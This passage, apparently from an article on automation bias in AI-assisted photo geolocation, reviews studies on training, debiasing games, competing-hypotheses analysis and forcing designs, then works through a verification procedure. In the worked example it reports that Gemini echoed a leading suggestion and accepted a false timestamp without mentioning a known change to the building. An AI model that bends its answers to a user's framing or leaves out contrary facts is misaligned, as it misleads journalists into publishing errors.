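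All the students practised on ten faults, and the researchers warned them that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During practice, the aid missed two faults for half the students and worked perfectly for the rest. In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. It later missed another and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

| Error in the test | Warning only | Warning and missed faults in training |
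|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Ordered the wrong repair | about 74% | about 74% |

The warning alone did little, since most of the students who had received only a warning overlooked the first missed fault. They did about as well as the others on the second, so they may have learned as much from a single real failure as the others had from training. In a newsroom, learning that way could mean publishing an error. The groups were tiny, though, and 18.2% is two students out of eleven.

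The training did nothing to prevent commission errors. During practice, the aid failed only by missing faults, so students learned to watch the system when the aid was silent but kept trusting the aid's diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from their laboratory in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during practice. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. The researchers conclude that trainees need to see every function of an aid fail.

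A geolocation course that used only photos for which the model names the wrong town might help an investigator reject a wrong suggestion, such as Marenza, without helping her notice a detail the model missed, such as the old concert poster on the hotel wall. The course would also need photos for which the model names the right town but leaves out a telling detail.

More checking would not have prevented every error. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings during the earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who missed it. But about a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had called up every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They resemble the investigator who sees the headland on the wrong side and decides that someone must have mirrored the photo. She has already found the contrary evidence and needs practice in interpreting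 it.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. Dietrich Manzey co-wrote both works. The findings are compatible because training reduced only one kind of error at one point in a test, which is far less than preventing the bias.

Trainers would have to plant the errors. If a model is right for 90% of photos, a course with 20 photos has about a 12% chance of containing no wrong suggestion (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). If trainers plant too many, for example in half the photos, trainees may learn to ignore a tool that is usually right. To detect this, trainers would have to count the correct locations that trainees reject as well as the wrong ones they accept.

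Trainees would also need to find out what they had missed. In the spacecraft experiment, students recorded every fault they noticed, and the researchers gave them feedback after each 20-minute unit. Working journalists rarely get such feedback, because they usually learn that a location they published was wrong only if a reader or a rival notices.

### Games and videos against bias

Other training targets biases in general. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested computer games and videos that the US intelligence community's research agency had funded for this purpose. Players act as amateur detectives and make decisions that tend to bring out a bias. After each level, they get an explanation of the biases, feedback on how biased their own decisions were and more practice. The videos explain the same biases with acted examples but offer no practice or feedback.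 A video takes about half an hour and a game about an hour.

In one experiment on anchoring and two other biases, researchers randomly assigned 269 people in Pittsburgh to a training game or a training video, and tested them before the training, straight afterwards and 12 weeks later. Anchoring fell by a medium to large amount in both groups and was still lower after 12 weeks, with an effect size of 0.63 for the game and 0.66 for the video. In a similar experiment with 278 people, the game reduced confirmation bias more than the video did, with effect sizes of 0.58 and 0.26 after eight weeks.

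The evidence that training reduced anchoring is weaker because the study had no untrained group. Participants may have improved partly because they were taking a similar test for the second or third time. The researchers rotated versions of the test, which controls for differences in difficulty but not for practice. Random assignment allows a fairer comparison for confirmation bias, since both groups took the same tests and the game players improved more than the video viewers. The two groups improved equally on anchoring, so comparing them does not separate the effect of training from that of practice.

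Knowing about a bias also turned out to be different from avoiding it. Straight after the training on confirmation bias, video viewers were better than game players at recognising and telling apart the biases they had learned about, scoring 69 out of 100 against 59. But the game players showed less confirmation bias. A newsroom that gives its staff a talk and a quiz on automation bias could therefore see high quiz scores without any fall in the number of wrong locations.

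Both experiments measured bias with written problems that participants knew were part of a study. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether the confirmation-bias game would affect a decision that people didn't connect with the training. The participants were 290 graduate business students in Paris. Most played the game either before or after working on a case about motor racing in one of their ordinary classes.

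In one teaching case, a racing team must decide whether to race on a cold day. The story and the potential winnings favour racing. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines have failed and, on its own, shows no clear pattern. A second graph, with a different scale, shows the races in which the engines survived. Students must compare the two to see that the engine will almost certainly fail. An investigator who looks at street-level images of Marenza but of no other town makes a mistake similar to that of a student who looks only at the first graph.

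Of the students who had already played the training game, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of those who had not. These percentages give a relative reduction of about 19%, but the figure in the paper's abstract is 29%. The effect was not significantly weaker for students who had trained six or seven weeks earlier than for those who had trained within the previous 11 days.

Students chose their own training sessions rather than being randomly assigned to the two groups, so the more careful ones may have signed up for earlier dates. Trained students scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking, but the training could have caused that. When Sellier and colleagues compared only students who had played within three days of the case, before or after, the gap grew to 48.0% against 72.7%. That makes self-selection a less likely explanation, but this comparison included only 94 students.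 PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* rightly points out that this is a single field experiment and needs to be repeated in other fields.

Even if the whole effect is real, most of the trained students still chose the worse option. A newsroom would also struggle to test whether a similar course works for its own staff. With one decision per person, it would need about 195 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 72% to 59%. To collect enough decisions, several news organisations could pool their staff, or each person could work on a series of photos.

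### The analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence analysts also learn a more formal method, the analysis of competing hypotheses. They draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, mark whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis, and favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. For the promenade photo, the columns would be Marenza, Castelvo and any other candidates. The palms would be consistent with all of them, but the headland would be inconsistent with Marenza.

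Handbooks from the US government and the British defence ministry include the analysis of competing hypotheses, but few studies have tested it. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested it with 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation, who had 14 months' experience on average. Half of them, chosen at random, got half a day's training in the method and were told to use it. All 50 then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 pieces of evidence, such as his language, and each tribe's share of the population. The most probable answer had a 46% chance of being right.

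| | Trained in the method | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how informative each item was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |

The trained analysts were more thorough in some ways but no more accurate. The study had too few people to rule out either a large benefit or a large harm, so the result is mainly a reason not to assume the method works.

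Only five of the trained analysts based their conclusion solely on the evidence against each tribe, as the method requires, while 19 also counted supporting evidence. The experiment therefore tested what people do after a half-day course, which is probably the training a newsroom would buy. Experts using the method may get different results.

Neglecting base rates matters in geolocation because some towns appear in many more photos than others. Suppose the clues in a photo fit two resorts equally well, but people post four times as many photos from one as from the other. The photo then has an 80% chance of coming from the more photographed resort, even though the table of evidence shows a tie.

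Counting the evidence against each place can also favour the wrong one. At Castelvo, a shop has changed its name and the hotel has a new awning, while at Marenza only the headland doesn't match. If the investigator counts mismatches, she will choose Marenza, which has one to Castelvo's two, even though the headland is much stronger evidence than a shop name or an awning. The method allows her to give the headland more weight, but Dhami and colleagues note that it doesn't specify how to judge the value of each item.

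### Deciding or waiting before the AI answers

As an alternative to training, a newsroom can change when its staff see the AI's suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several ways of doing this, which it calls cognitive forcing functions. The analysis covers 199 lay participants, who worked online. They looked at photos of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient three times in four.

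Some participants saw the system's suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with a confidence figure. In the forcing designs, participants either answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The figures in the table are for picking out the ingredient.

| | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
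| Right on all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | n/a |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people who used them still did much worse than people who had no AI. Their overall accuracy also hardly changed. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the figures imply that people using the forcing designs were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with about 72% for those who saw its answer at once. They seem to have rejected some good suggestions, which could be reasonable for a newsroom if it means accepting fewer bad ones.

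The experiment doesn't establish which forcing design is best because, across all questions, the individual designs did not differ significantly. This matters because a 30-second pause takes much less effort than a written first estimate. But a street takes much longer to examine than a plate of food, so the pause would probably have to be longer in geolocation.

*To Trust or to Think* reports that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs were also more helpful to participants who enjoy effortful thinking. Many open-source investigators presumably do, but a reporter who has to locate a clip before the evening bulletin may not. If a newsroom relies on staff to hide the AI's suggestion from themselves, those who most need to do so may be the most likely to skip that step.

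### One photo from start to finish

The promenade photo can show how a procedure based on this evidence might work. Suppose it arrives with the caption "Riot tonight" and no place name. The times in the table are invented but plausible for a photo of moderate difficulty.

| Step | Minutes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the clues and a first estimate | 8 | Tested elsewhere, on lay people judging meals |
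| Ask the model a neutral question | 2 | Tested on models, apparently not with investigators |
| List what would rule the suggested place out | 3 | Tested elsewhere, only as part of broader methods |
| Match fixed features independently | 20 | Apparently untested as a protection against AI errors |
| Have a colleague check without seeing the suggestion | 12 | Apparently untested |

The investigator starts by writing down what she sees: palms, a white balustrade, a long hotel with arches, a bandstand, a poster, and a headland on the left. She sketches a rough overhead view of the scene. Her first estimate is "northern half of this coast, fairly unsure". She keeps it vague because she could become as attached to her own guess as to a model's.

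She then uploads the photo without its caption in a new chat and asks, "Where was this taken?" without mentioning the coast. WITNESS staff found that Gemini correctly identified a photo of a missile strike in Kyiv when they asked a neutral question, but its answer was the Los Angeles fires when they suggested that. For the promenade photo, the model's answer is Marenza, with high confidence.

Before she opens a map, she writes down that she will reject Marenza if there is a headland on the right, or if the seafront shows no sign of a bandstand in current or older images. She also decides to accept that the photo is mirrored only if the lettering on the poster runs backwards. Setting these conditions first leaves her less room to explain away a mismatch. The racing students had learned in their game to look for evidence against a hypothesis, but nobody has measured how much that lesson contributed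 on its own.

An investigator can also ask the model for contradictions, but only after writing her own list. When WITNESS staff asked Gemini when a photo of a supermarket in Iraq had been taken, it accepted a false timestamp. It mentioned that the building had burned down only when they asked whether the photo showed the building as it looks now. A specific question like that may reveal something the model omitted, but the investigator has to think of the question herself.

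The satellite image of Marenza shows the headland on the right. The poster reads normally, so the photo isn't mirrored, and she rejects the town after three minutes. She spends the next 17 minutes searching north along the coast, following her first estimate. At Castelvo, she finds the hotel, the bandstand and the headland in the right positions. She also reads the poster, which wasn't in the model's answer. It advertises a concert from three summers ago, so the photo is probably too old to show tonight's riot.

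No study seems to show how often matching fixed features reveals that an AI model has suggested the wrong town. Careful matching can also fail, as it did for the military analyst in the crowd experiment.

Finally, a colleague gets the photo without her notes or the model's answer. Locating it from scratch could take him hours, so she gives him the coordinates of three seafronts in random order, including Marenza and Castelvo. She doesn't tell him where the candidates came from, and he can answer "none of these". He compares each one with the photo and picks Castelvo after 12 minutes. His check is less independent than a full search because he sees only places she selected, but he doesn't know which answer she hopes to hear.

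She records the whole sequence, including the model's wrong answer and the feature that ruled it out. An editor can use this log to repeat the check and, over time, to see how often the model is wrong on the newsroom's own photos. Keeping the log may also discourage staff from following good suggestions, as expecting a review did in Almog's experiment.

### Where to spend the time

The procedure takes 45 minutes per photo, so a newsroom that located 20 photos a day this way would need 15 hours of staff time. Few could spare that, and the colleague's check is the easiest step to cut back.

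Suppose a model suggests locations for 1,000 photos and gets 100 of them wrong. An investigator rejects 90 of the wrong locations and accepts all 900 correct ones. A colleague then spends 12 minutes checking each of the 910 accepted locations and catches seven of the ten remaining errors. This second check takes 182 hours, or 26 hours for each error caught.

The investigator's first estimates could be used to choose the photos where a second check would be most useful. Suppose that on 200 photos she first thought of a different place but then accepted the model's answer, and that eight of the ten errors are among them. Checking only those photos would take 40 hours and, at the same success rate, catch between five and six errors, or about seven hours per error. This saving depends on her first estimates being independent of the model's mistakes. If the palms and the balustrade had made her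 think of Marenza too, the photo would not be among the 200, and no colleague would check it.
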